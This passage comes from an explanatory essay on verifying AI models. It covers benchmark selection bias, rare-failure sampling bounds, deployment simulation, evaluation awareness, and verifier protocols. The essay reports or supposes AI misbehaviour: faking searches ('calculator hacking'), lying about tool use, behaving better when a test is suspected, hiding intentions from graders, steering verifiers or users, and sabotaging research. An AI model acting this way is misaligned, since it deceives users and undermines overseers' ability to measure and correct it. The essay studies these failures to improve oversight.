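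In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) derived the conditions under which judges are more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, and concluded that all types of judges show this effect in almost all cases. Finding it in a particular person or model is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with that judge.

### Benchmarks filtered against existing models

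Developers of AI benchmarks often deliberately select questions by outcome, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected very hard academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Contributors put each question to several leading models, and it reached human review only if the models failed or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that passed this filter, and reviewers reduced these to 2,500.

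Phan and colleagues then asked eight models for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Accuracy ranged from 2.7% to 13.4%, and calibration error from 73% to 89%. To compute this error, they grouped answers by stated confidence, squared the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, averaged the squares and took the square root. They interpreted the high errors as evidence that the models fail to recognise when questions exceed their capabilities.

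The filter makes that reading uncertain. When accuracy is close to zero, calibration error is close to the confidence the model states. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show a calibration error of about 90% if someone kept only the mistakes it made with 90% confidence. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low accuracy is partly by design, and the same is true of the calibration error. To work out how much of the error comes from the filter, someone would need the models' confidence on the questions it rejected.

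Selecting questions based on whether a model answered them correctly can make a well-calibrated model look badly calibrated. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested models on official practice material for the US medical licensing exam, which examiners wrote for people. When GPT-4 gave an answer an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. If a tester kept all of GPT-4's errors and one in ten of its right answers, its accuracy at 0.96 would fall from 93% to 57%, close to GPT-3.5's.

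SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, used a looser filter. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that question writers looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. How much this distorts calibration depends on why the model is uncertain. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on a group of questions. If it has an independent 90% chance of being right on every attempt at every question, the filter keeps questions it missed by chance, and a fresh attempt is still right 90% of the time. If it always gets 90% of the questions right and always misses the rest, the filter removes every question it can answer.

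Wei and colleagues measured confidence in two ways. They asked four OpenAI models to state their confidence as a percentage, and all four consistently overstated it. They also asked the models each question 100 times and counted how often the most common answer came up. For o1-preview, that frequency roughly matched accuracy. Both measurements used the same filtered questions, so the filter alone can't easily explain why only the frequency looked calibrated. At least some of the overconfidence probably came from how the models turn uncertainty into a stated percentage.

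To check the filter, they also tested models from Anthropic, which the filter had not used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, so the questions were also hard for a model from outside OpenAI. The filter could still have changed measured calibration for other companies' models, because different models may make the same mistakes.

*GRACE* (2025) compares people and models on the same adversarial questions, which reveal their clues one at a time. It penalises a model most for confident mistakes made before people know the answer. The best human teams were more accurate and better calibrated than the models, even as more clues made the questions easier. But if the questions were chosen to be especially hard for models, some of that advantage could come from the selection.

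### Newer models on the same questions

Models released after a benchmark was built were not used to filter its questions, so they might seem to give a clean measurement. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists February 2026 results from Scale AI, a data company that helped create the benchmark. The table compares some of them with the original results. Its last column adds accuracy to calibration error, which gives a rough upper limit on a model's average stated confidence.

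| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (original results) | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (original results) | 4.6% | 88% | 93% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 96% |

The newer models' much lower calibration errors may not mean that they are more cautious. Gemini's error fell from 88% to 50% while its accuracy rose by 41 points, so the improvement could have come entirely from more correct answers. GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 must have stated lower average confidence than the upper limits for the older models, but the older models' actual averages may also have been below those limits. Accuracy has continued to rise. *All evaluations*, from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, lists Claude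 Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. At 55.5% accuracy, a model that stated 100% confidence on every question would have a calibration error of 44.5%.

The old filter can still affect a new model if the two models make similar mistakes. Suppose a calibrated new model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence in each and gets 900 right. An older model fails 180 of those 900 questions and 80 of the 100 that the new model gets wrong. A benchmark made of the older model's failures contains 260 questions, and the new model gets 180 of them, or 69%, right. It looks overconfident by 21 points, even though nobody used its answers to select the questions. The size of the real effect depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated.

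Filtering also increases the share of questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. If 20 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key and a model misses 10% of the other 980, the filter keeps 118 questions, 17% of which have a wrong key. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam could be incorrect. SimpleQA's creators accepted a question only if two people had independently reached the same answer, and they estimate an error rate of about 3%.

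*HLE-Verified* (2026) measured how correcting Humanity's Last Exam changes the results. On the revised questions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 19% to 49%, and its calibration error fell from 74% to 45%. Across the whole set, the calibration error fell from 56% to 49%. Bad answer keys therefore explain a small part of the overall error. The remaining error could reflect real overconfidence, errors shared with the older models, or both.

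Training these models to report lower confidence until they look calibrated on such a benchmark would be a mistake. GPT-4o could have reduced its calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam almost to zero by reporting 3% confidence in every answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) similarly points out that a model which is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error. The model in the opening example could likewise learn from its 200 selected questions to report 50% where it used to report 90%. In ordinary use it would still be right 90% of the time on such questions, so a verifier that adopted its new numbers would trust its answers too little.

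## What happens when the questions are sampled from deployment?

Sampling questions from deployment avoids selection bias, because neither the verifier nor the stronger model chooses what gets tested. The result estimates the disagreement rate in actual use. Suppose the verifier draws 3,000 questions, discusses each one with the model, and still differs from it by more than ε on 60 of them. The estimated disagreement rate is 2%, with a 95% margin of about plus or minus half a percentage point. The margin depends on the sample size and barely changes whether the model answers a million questions a year or a billion.

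This works well for disagreements and errors that are fairly common. It works badly for rare ones.

### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose the verifier finds no failure in n sampled questions. If the true failure rate is p and the questions are independent, a clean result has probability (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

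$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 questions without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in ten million uses. To lower the bound to one expected failure in ten million uses, the verifier would need 30 million such questions, three times the number of uses. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, so 3,000 questions from 300 long conversations would probably provide less evidence.

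Researchers at OpenAI have run into this limit even with large samples. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested models on about 100,000 conversations, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs 0.003% of the time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had described before. They assumed that their audit would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 sampled responses, the lowest rate they could reliably detect was 0.00286%. This is close to the first study's threshold despite seven times as much data, because they assumed that noticing an unknown failure takes at least ten examples rather than one.

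Statistical methods can reduce the number of sampled responses needed. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use about a thirtieth as many to estimate how often a small model misbehaves, by comparing it with a less safe variant in which the same behaviour is common. But the result comes from one small model, and the method requires someone to know which behaviour to look for.

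### Rare errors with high stakes

A low failure rate is reassuring only if no single failure does much harm. If one use in 100,000 triggers an error that costs $10 million, and there are no other errors, the average cost is $100 per use. A random sample of 3,000 questions has about a 3% chance of including such an error, so 97% of verifiers who ran this test would estimate the average cost at zero. Most of the others would estimate it at about $3,300 per use. No verifier's estimate would be close to $100, although the estimates would average $100 across many verifiers.

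Larger samples can catch rarer failures, but they are still likely to miss the rarest ones. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues use this case to explain why sampling can't replace tests aimed at extreme risks. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which summarises the same work, states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

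### Questions without a known answer

The verifier can measure disagreement on any question because it needs only the two probabilities. It needs the right answer to measure errors, and for many questions in real use, nobody can look that answer up.

Scoring only the questions with known answers changes the question distribution. Suppose 1,800 of the 3,000 sampled questions have known answers and the model gets all of them right. The 3/n bound then gives a failure rate of at most 0.17% on questions with known answers. The bound doesn't cover the other 40%, so the failure rate over all use could be as high as about 40%. Questions that people can't check are presumably harder on average, though the model might do equally well on them.

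Another option is to look for misconduct instead of wrong answers. Williams and colleagues had an AI grader label each response for problems such as lying about tool use, which the grader can often spot without knowing the answer to the user's question. For deceptive behaviour, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, so the measurement would fail if future models left out key steps or learned to hide their intentions. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld the reasoning, the average forecast for such misconduct was off by a factor of 4.0 instead of 3.6. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is worrying because an agreement protocol depends on the model reporting how uncertain it is.

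Users' reactions are a third source of evidence. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to search people's responses to an answer for signs of failure. This requires no answer key, but it can reveal only errors that show up in the user's reply, so it may miss confident, plausible mistakes.

All of these methods miss some failures, which weakens the 3/n bound. If a grader catches a fraction r of failures, whatever they are, the bound becomes 3/(rn), so catching half of them doubles it. If the model makes only errors that the grader can't recognise, r is zero and a sample with no detected failures gives no bound.

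### Replaying real conversations

Before releasing a model, developers want to know how it will behave, but it has no users yet. In December 2025, OpenAI's researchers proposed "production evals", which take real conversations with an older model and have the new model write the next response. Williams and colleagues developed this into a method they call deployment simulation.

The researchers draw user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and delete everything after each one. The candidate model then writes a response. An automated audit searches these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic and compare the rates with their forecasts. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

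OpenAI says the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. By comparison, the company's tests on deliberately difficult prompts give little idea of how often failures occur in use. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 responses.

| Type of content | On difficult prompts | Forecast by simulation | In real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21,000 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
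| Hate | 5,700 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violence | 16,900 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0 | 12.0 | 11.4 |

OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.4 system card that error rates on the difficult prompts don't represent average traffic. No single correction factor would convert them to real rates, because the gap varies by category. The rate on difficult prompts was about 150 times the real rate for hate and more than 1,200 times for violence, while the test for non-violent wrongdoing found no failures.

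The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. Williams and colleagues point out that it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those are the important cases, but nobody can identify them until after release, so this comparison also selects by outcome. The researchers also revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results, and later corrected errors in the analysis. They therefore don't treat their final comparison with the difficult prompts as confirmatory.

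The simulation's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, about a twentieth of the real rate of 35.2. However, an audit of simulated responses would have caught the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

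Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. If the simulation had reproduced the real environment perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tools are the hardest part to simulate, because an AI agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change outside systems, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model make up the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only services, a GPT-5.4 judge could no longer tell simulated from real work. The judge picked the simulated version as real 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the model lacked that access.

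Replaying conversations gives an unbiased sample only of the traffic the developer includes. The ChatGPT study left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who had opted out. Outsiders have even less data. Sheahan and Carroll tried WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' conversations with older models from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were usable for ordinary chat, but the errors for six categories connected with agents' work were about 37 times as large as those for the other categories.

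### Recognising a test

Random selection doesn't help if the model behaves differently during tests. The effect depends on how often it suspects a test in each setting. Suppose a model fails on 1% of questions when it believes that it is in real use and never fails when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a fraction s of test cases and a fraction t of real ones, then

$$\text{measured failure rate} = (1-s)\times 1\%, \qquad \text{real failure rate} = (1-t)\times 1\%.$$

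With s = 0.99 and t = 0.054, the test shows a failure rate of 0.01%, while the real rate is about 0.95%. If s is also close to 0.054, the two rates nearly match, even though the model still behaves better whenever it suspects a test.

These values of s and t are realistic. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work. It labelled as evaluations at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real traffic and 5.1% of those from replayed conversations. In its written reasoning, the model explicitly considered that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in traditional alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

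Even if a model identifies replayed conversations as tests no more often than real ones on average, it could still recognise the few replayed conversations that matter. A model that can recognise tests may not behave differently in them, although OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

Other work suggests that it will get harder to prevent models from recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell 413 test records from 333 real ones. Each model's score is how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

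Li and colleagues also found that replayed conversations originally written by some model families look more like real use than others, even after the team regenerated up to nine of the most recent messages. A replayed conversation therefore keeps some traces of the model that wrote its earlier turns. This weakness may matter less for OpenAI's simulations, which replay conversations with a close predecessor of the model under test.

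Some developers now routinely compare tests with deployment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that the model mentions being tested about as often in most of its safety evaluations as in deployment. The exception is a set of attempts to get around the model's safeguards, where the developers expected more such remarks. For cases where behaviour is known to differ between tests and deployment, *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit that narrows the safety claim instead of trying to remove the difference.

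The most dangerous tasks, though, may have no real traffic to match. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet uses these models for. A random sample of current use would omit these tasks, and if they were added by hand, a model could reasonably suspect that any of them was a test.

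In an agreement protocol, the verifier can sample answers that the model has already given to real users, when it was not being tested. But the protocol then continues with follow-up questions, and few ordinary users question a model in that way, so the model may recognise the test at that point. Its later answers may therefore not be typical of real use, even if its first probability is.

### Drift, and influence over what users ask

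The questions can also change between sampling and use. If nothing else changes, the wδ bound from the discussion of agreement theorems limits the damage, but only for questions that could have appeared in the sample. A new tool or a more capable model can lead people to ask questions that nobody asked before. OpenAI expects any new model to change what people ask, especially as they adapt to what it can do.

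In the ChatGPT data, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more while a single model was deployed than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions. The finding still suggests sampling from the most recent weeks and sampling again after release. The drift measured so far was modest, as the factor of 2.5 above indicates, but the models compared were from the same series and had similar uses. Williams and colleagues caution against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

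Drift could also be a means of manipulation. A stronger model doesn't choose the sampled questions, but its answers affect which questions users bring next. Suppose it gives vague, unhelpful answers to hard questions until users take most of them elsewhere, and their share falls from 5% to 1%. In the earlier example, where the parties' probabilities differed by 0.02 on routine questions and by 0.40 on hard ones, the mean gap becomes

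$$0.99 \times 0.02 + 0.01 \times 0.40 = 0.0238,$$

down from 0.039. The sample is still perfectly random and correctly describes current use. The model has merely become less useful, and the verifier might mistake this for better agreement. There seems to be no experiment showing a model doing this on purpose. Ordinary training for user satisfaction might have a similar effect without any intention behind it, and a verifier could watch for both by tracking how the mix of questions changes.

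### A safety case that depends on deployment questions

One response to drift is to keep training the model on the questions it meets in use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, make this part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. Developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge rewards the winner. The judge here is a model that simulates human judgement.

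The argument has four steps:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The third step relies on questions from deployment. Every answer and action the system produces in use goes through debate, and developers retrain it on the results at regular intervals, so the training follows any drift in the questions. A model that behaved well only during its original training would face the same rewards in deployment. This process corrects the model as well as measuring it, unlike a test on a sample.

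Nobody can check the answers directly, so the second step compares debate with an imaginary procedure that explores every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge consider each line. This procedure would be far too large to run. Developers would have to prove that debate reaches nearly the same answers, and separately argue that the full procedure would usually be right. The second claim depends on judges making few systematic errors, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be among the hardest things to establish.

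The fourth step requires low stakes, a condition they take from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Let ρ be the most harm that any single decision can do, and k the number of decisions between one round of retraining and the next. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything that could be lost. Over T decisions, the total loss relative to a perfectly aligned system is then of order

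$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T,$$

where ε′ is the error rate that remains after training. The first term is the cost of adapting to new questions, and per decision it shrinks over time. The second never does. With ε′ = 0.1% and ten million decisions, it equals 10,000ρ, the same 10,000 failures that a clean sample of 3,000 questions can't exclude. If each costs a few minutes of a researcher's time, the company can live with that. If one of them could let a dangerous system escape, it can't.

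Buhl and colleagues therefore try to keep individual errors small. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a paper after a fixed period. The company then resets everything. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, and argue that sabotaging a paper would take some number Z of bad actions within one run.

A low average error rate isn't quite enough to show that sabotage is unlikely. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten in one run is about one in nine million. But a model that makes no errors in nine runs and ten in the next has the same average error rate and succeeds at sabotage in one run out of ten. Resetting the datacentre between runs doesn't prevent this, because all ten errors fall within a single run. The argument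 needs a limit on errors in each run, or evidence that they don't cluster.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth step of their argument fails by definition in a high-stakes setting. The third fails too, because retraining comes too late if the first serious error is already a disaster. Developers would then need some other assurance that the model won't change its behaviour after training. Even in low-stakes settings, nobody yet knows how to rule out a model avoiding certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and suggest that it might first be used to supervise AI systems doing safety research under tight restrictions.

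## What happens when the verifier picks questions to expose errors?

A verifier that looks for errors can find failures that a random sample would almost certainly miss. Take a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses, and suppose that half of these cases involve drug doses for newborns, a topic that makes up 0.1% of use. Within that topic, the failure rate is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.00001}{0.001} = 0.5\%,$$

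or one question in 200. A verifier that asks only about newborn doses needs about 600 questions for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, while a random sample would need about 300,000.

A verifier that picks questions to expose errors learns only about the topics it picks. If the model makes no errors on 600 questions about newborn doses, the verifier can conclude that the model fails on at most 0.5% of such questions, so the topic accounts for at most five failures per million uses. The other half of the failures are on other topics, and more questions about newborns won't reveal them. The verifier therefore needs a good guess about where the errors are, which is hard when it knows less than the model.

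### Errors the verifier can recognise

The verifier must also recognize an error when it sees one. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had language models question other models in a protocol called prover–verifier deliberation. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five subclaims. The verifier, usually a smaller model, accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the subclaim that looks weakest.

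The paper separates errors of reasoning from errors of knowledge. In a long chemistry derivation, a verifier can ask how step two follows from step one and catch a wrong sign without knowing the answer. But if the model confidently states a false fact, the verifier has to already know the truth to catch the error.

A search that stops finding errors is hard to interpret, because the model may still make errors that the verifier can't recognise. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 40 in reasoning and 60 in knowledge, and the verifier recognises only the reasoning errors. Once developers have corrected those 40, the verifier finds nothing more, however long it searches, even though the model still makes the other 60.

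### Most conflicts can be false alarms

A conflict between the verifier and the model may also be the verifier's own mistake. Suppose the model is wrong on 2% of questions and the verifier on 5%, and their errors are independent. Among 10,000 questions, the number on which exactly one of them is wrong is

$$\underbrace{10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.95}_{\text{model wrong: } 190} \;+\; \underbrace{10{,}000 \times 0.98 \times 0.05}_{\text{verifier wrong: } 490} \;=\; 680.$$

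The verifier is wrong in 490 of the 680 cases, or about 72%. If developers changed the model's answer to match the verifier's whenever the two disagreed, they would fix 190 answers but introduce 490 errors, which would raise the model's error rate from 2% to 5%.

The problem gets worse as the model improves. With the verifier's error rate still at 5%, the shares are:

| Model's error rate | Conflicts that are the verifier's fault |
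|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 2% | 72% |
| 0.2% | 96% |

Both parties are wrong on another 10 questions. If these are yes/no questions, both give the same wrong answer, so the search misses the error. This happens more often when the two tend to make the same mistakes. If the verifier is wrong on half of the 200 questions the model gets wrong, 100 of the model's errors never show up as conflicts, and the verifier is at fault in 80% of the conflicts that remain.

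Asking a second person to settle each conflict helps a lot if they make different mistakes from the verifier. On yes/no questions, a second person who is also wrong 5% of the time, independently of the verifier, would side with the verifier on about 180 of the 190 real errors and 25 of the 490 false alarms. Only 12% of the confirmed conflicts would then be false alarms, compared with 58% if the second person repeats half of the verifier's mistakes.

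### Paying people to fool a model

Some practical evidence comes from adversarial data collection, in which researchers pay people to write questions that a language model gets wrong. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), the model classified statements about a short passage as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each writer received a passage and one of these three labels, and had to write a statement that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. The writer saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.

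Two other people then checked each statement that had fooled the model, and a third broke ties. After each round, the team trained a stronger model on the results and started again. The table gives errors as a percentage of all the statements people wrote.

| Round | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Share confirmed | Mean attempts per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% | 3.4 |
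| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 49% | 6.4 |

Across the three rounds, about half of the apparent errors were not confirmed. The confirmed share fell after stronger models replaced the first one, as expected from the calculation above, although the higher limit on attempts may have contributed. Untrained writers still averaged less than five minutes per confirmed error.

The writers, acting as the verifier, had two advantages in searching for errors: they understood the passages better than the models did, and anyone who could read a passage could settle a dispute about it. A verifier that is weaker than the model it questions has neither advantage.

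### What a reward for disagreement encourages

Rewarding the verifier for every disagreement encourages it to write ambiguous questions. Suppose a clear but hard question takes ten minutes to write and exposes a real error 20% of the time. An ambiguous question takes one minute, and the two parties disagree on it half the time because they read it differently. The table shows the reward for an hour of each kind of work under three rules, assuming that other people recognise a real error 95% of the time and guess with even odds on ambiguous questions.

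| Payment rule | Hard, clear questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| One point per disagreement | 1.2 | 30 |
| One point if two other people both side with the verifier | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| The same, but minus one point if they don't | 1.0 | −15 |

Requiring two people to confirm a disagreement doesn't remove the incentive to write ambiguous questions, because they are so quick to write that the verifier is still well rewarded when only a quarter of the disagreements are confirmed. Penalising unconfirmed disagreements removes it, but also discourages the verifier from reporting real errors that other people would fail to recognise, which may be the most valuable ones to find.

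Nie and colleagues paid their bonus only for confirmed errors, but an expert who reviewed a sample of the confirmed statements found that 3–4% were ambiguous or had a debatable label.

### Do the questions carry over to ordinary use?

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested how the incentive to fool a model affects the questions people write. They recruited 741 writers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group tried to fool the language model BERT, another tried to fool the language model ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups used the same Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions for each. The base pay was 75 cents per passage. Writers in the first two groups earned another 15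 cents for every question the model got wrong, so fooling it with all five would double their pay.

Trying to fool the model made the questions only slightly harder. BERT gave exactly the expected answer to 32.5% of the ordinary questions and to 29.6% of a random selection of the questions meant to fool it. When a model fails this often on ordinary questions, deliberately searching for its errors makes little difference. The comparison used only passages on which someone had fooled BERT, which if anything exaggerates the difference.

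The incentive had a clearer effect on what people asked about. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 103 of the questions meant to fool BERT and 50 of those that did. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at dates and that writers noticed this and asked about other things. That makes sense when looking for errors, but the resulting set contains much less evidence about dates than ordinary use would require.

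The researchers then trained new models on either adversarial or ordinary questions, in equal amounts. Training on adversarial questions helped models answer other adversarial questions. RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, scored 9.1 points higher on questions that people had written to fool it in an earlier project. On more ordinary material, adversarial training usually gave worse results. BERT did significantly better after ordinary training on 9 of 12 outside datasets, by more than 10 points on six of them. On a set of biomedical questions, it scored 35.1% after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it. The main exception was DROP, a dataset that other researchers had also built adversarially.

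Training only on the adversarial questions that had fooled the model lowered its score further. On SQuAD, a widely used set of reading questions, BERT scored 56.4% after training on ordinary questions, 51.9% after training on a random selection of adversarial ones, and 42.6% after training on those that had fooled it. Selecting questions by whether they fool the model distorts measured calibration, and apparently also makes the questions less representative as training material.

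Nie and colleagues, by contrast, added their adversarial statements to the ordinary training data and found no harm on ordinary tests. When they trained RoBERTa on adversarial statements alone, its accuracy on one ordinary test fell from 92.6% to 83.5%, though the training set was also much smaller. Both studies are compatible with using a search to supplement ordinary questions, not replace them.

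This evidence about coverage is indirect, because it concerns what models learn from the questions, not what a verifier learns about the model. OpenAI's deployment forecasts are more direct evidence, and in them failure rates on deliberately difficult prompts had no fixed relation to failure rates in real use.

The errors also depend partly on the model. The first test set in Adversarial NLI consists entirely of statements that fooled BERT, so BERT scored zero on it. RoBERTa, trained on the same ordinary data, got 47.6% of them right. A verifier therefore can't assume that an old collection of failures covers a new model's weaknesses. The models in both studies are far weaker than today's, so their accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but the incentive to leave topics where a model does well should be the same with any model.

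### Questions the model can predict or steer

A model can also learn a verifier's fixed habits. If the verifier always checks dates and never checks names, a model that is careful with dates and careless with names will pass. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training that rewards good answers to the verifier's questions will favour the same behaviour.

Adversarial NLI gives a small hint of this effect. The researchers reserved some writers' statements for testing, so no model trained on those writers' work. Before any adversarial training, RoBERTa scored about the same on the reserved writers' statements (31.4%) as on the full test set (31.1%). After training on the other writers' statements, it scored 49.7% on the reserved writers' and 53.7% overall. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible, and most of the improvement did carry over to new writers. But the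 gap appeared only after training, and BERT had a similar gap, so the models may have learned some of the writers' habits.

The model can also steer the questions of a verifier that has no fixed habits. A follow-up question usually depends on the last answer, so a model that explains a safe point at length and makes it interesting may lead the verifier to ask about that point next. In human consultancy experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite, many of the judges' errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

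### Mixing random checks with follow-ups

Zhang and colleagues use random checks to limit this influence. In the earlier conference example, the organiser lists all J requirements before the dialogue begins, and each random check exposes a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J. One passed check is weak evidence when J is large, so the protocol needs a rule for combining the results of several checks.

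The organiser keeps an evidence value that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the value by 1/q̄, where q̄ is an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes a check, allowing for the organiser's own mistakes. The organiser accepts the claim when the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of accepting a false claim. For δ = 5%, the value must reach 20. The organiser rejects the claim as soon as it fails a check, or if time runs out before the value reaches 1/δ.

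The rule works because the evidence value behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is at best fair. If the claim is false and the value is currently M, it rises to M/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise drops to zero. Its expected next value is therefore at most

$$\bar q \times \frac{M}{\bar q} + (1-\bar q)\times 0 = M.$$

A gambler who starts such a game with $1 has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching $20. The same limit applies to a false claim, no matter how the model answers or when the organiser stops.

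The organiser will also want to pursue suspicious answers. To allow this, Zhang and colleagues fix a probability λ before each round. With probability λ the organiser checks a random requirement, and otherwise asks whatever the dialogue suggests. The model sees the question but not the reason for it. If the organiser carries out a check correctly with probability at least c, then

$$\bar q = 1 - \frac{c\,\lambda}{J}.$$

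This bound doesn't rely on the follow-up questions. They may catch many errors, but the guarantee holds even if the model steers all of them to harmless points. The model can't steer the random checks, because the list of checks was complete before it gave its first answer.

The guarantee requires many checks. For 100 requirements, δ = 5% and c = 0.9, a review of only random checks needs 332 passes. If only a fifth of the questions are random, it needs 1,663. With perfect checking, the all-random review would still need 299, or about 3J. The 3/n rule from deployment sampling applies here too, because a single conflict among 100 requirements is a rare error on a smaller scale. An organiser who never made mistakes could determine whether there is a conflict by checking all 100 requirements once.

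Random checks are much more efficient when an error affects many of them. If every false claim violated at least a tenth of its requirements, 29 perfect random checks would catch a false claim with about 95% probability, however long the list. Some mathematical tests are designed so that a single error affects many of the possible checks. To check whether the product of two matrices A and B is C, the verifier can pick a random column t of zeros and ones and compare A(Bt) with Ct. If even one entry in C is wrong, the two results differ with probability at least one half.

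Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with one direct multiplication, assuming the same total effort for both. The five tests accept a false claim at most 3.3% of the time and a true claim at least 91.1% of the time, which meets the targets of 5% and 90%. The direct multiplication is exact in principle, but with the assumed chance of a human slip, it could accept a false claim up to 6.2% of the time. The five tests' advantage depends on how difficult Zhang and colleagues assume each task to be. When they halve the assumed difficulty of the direct multiplication, it meets both targets too.

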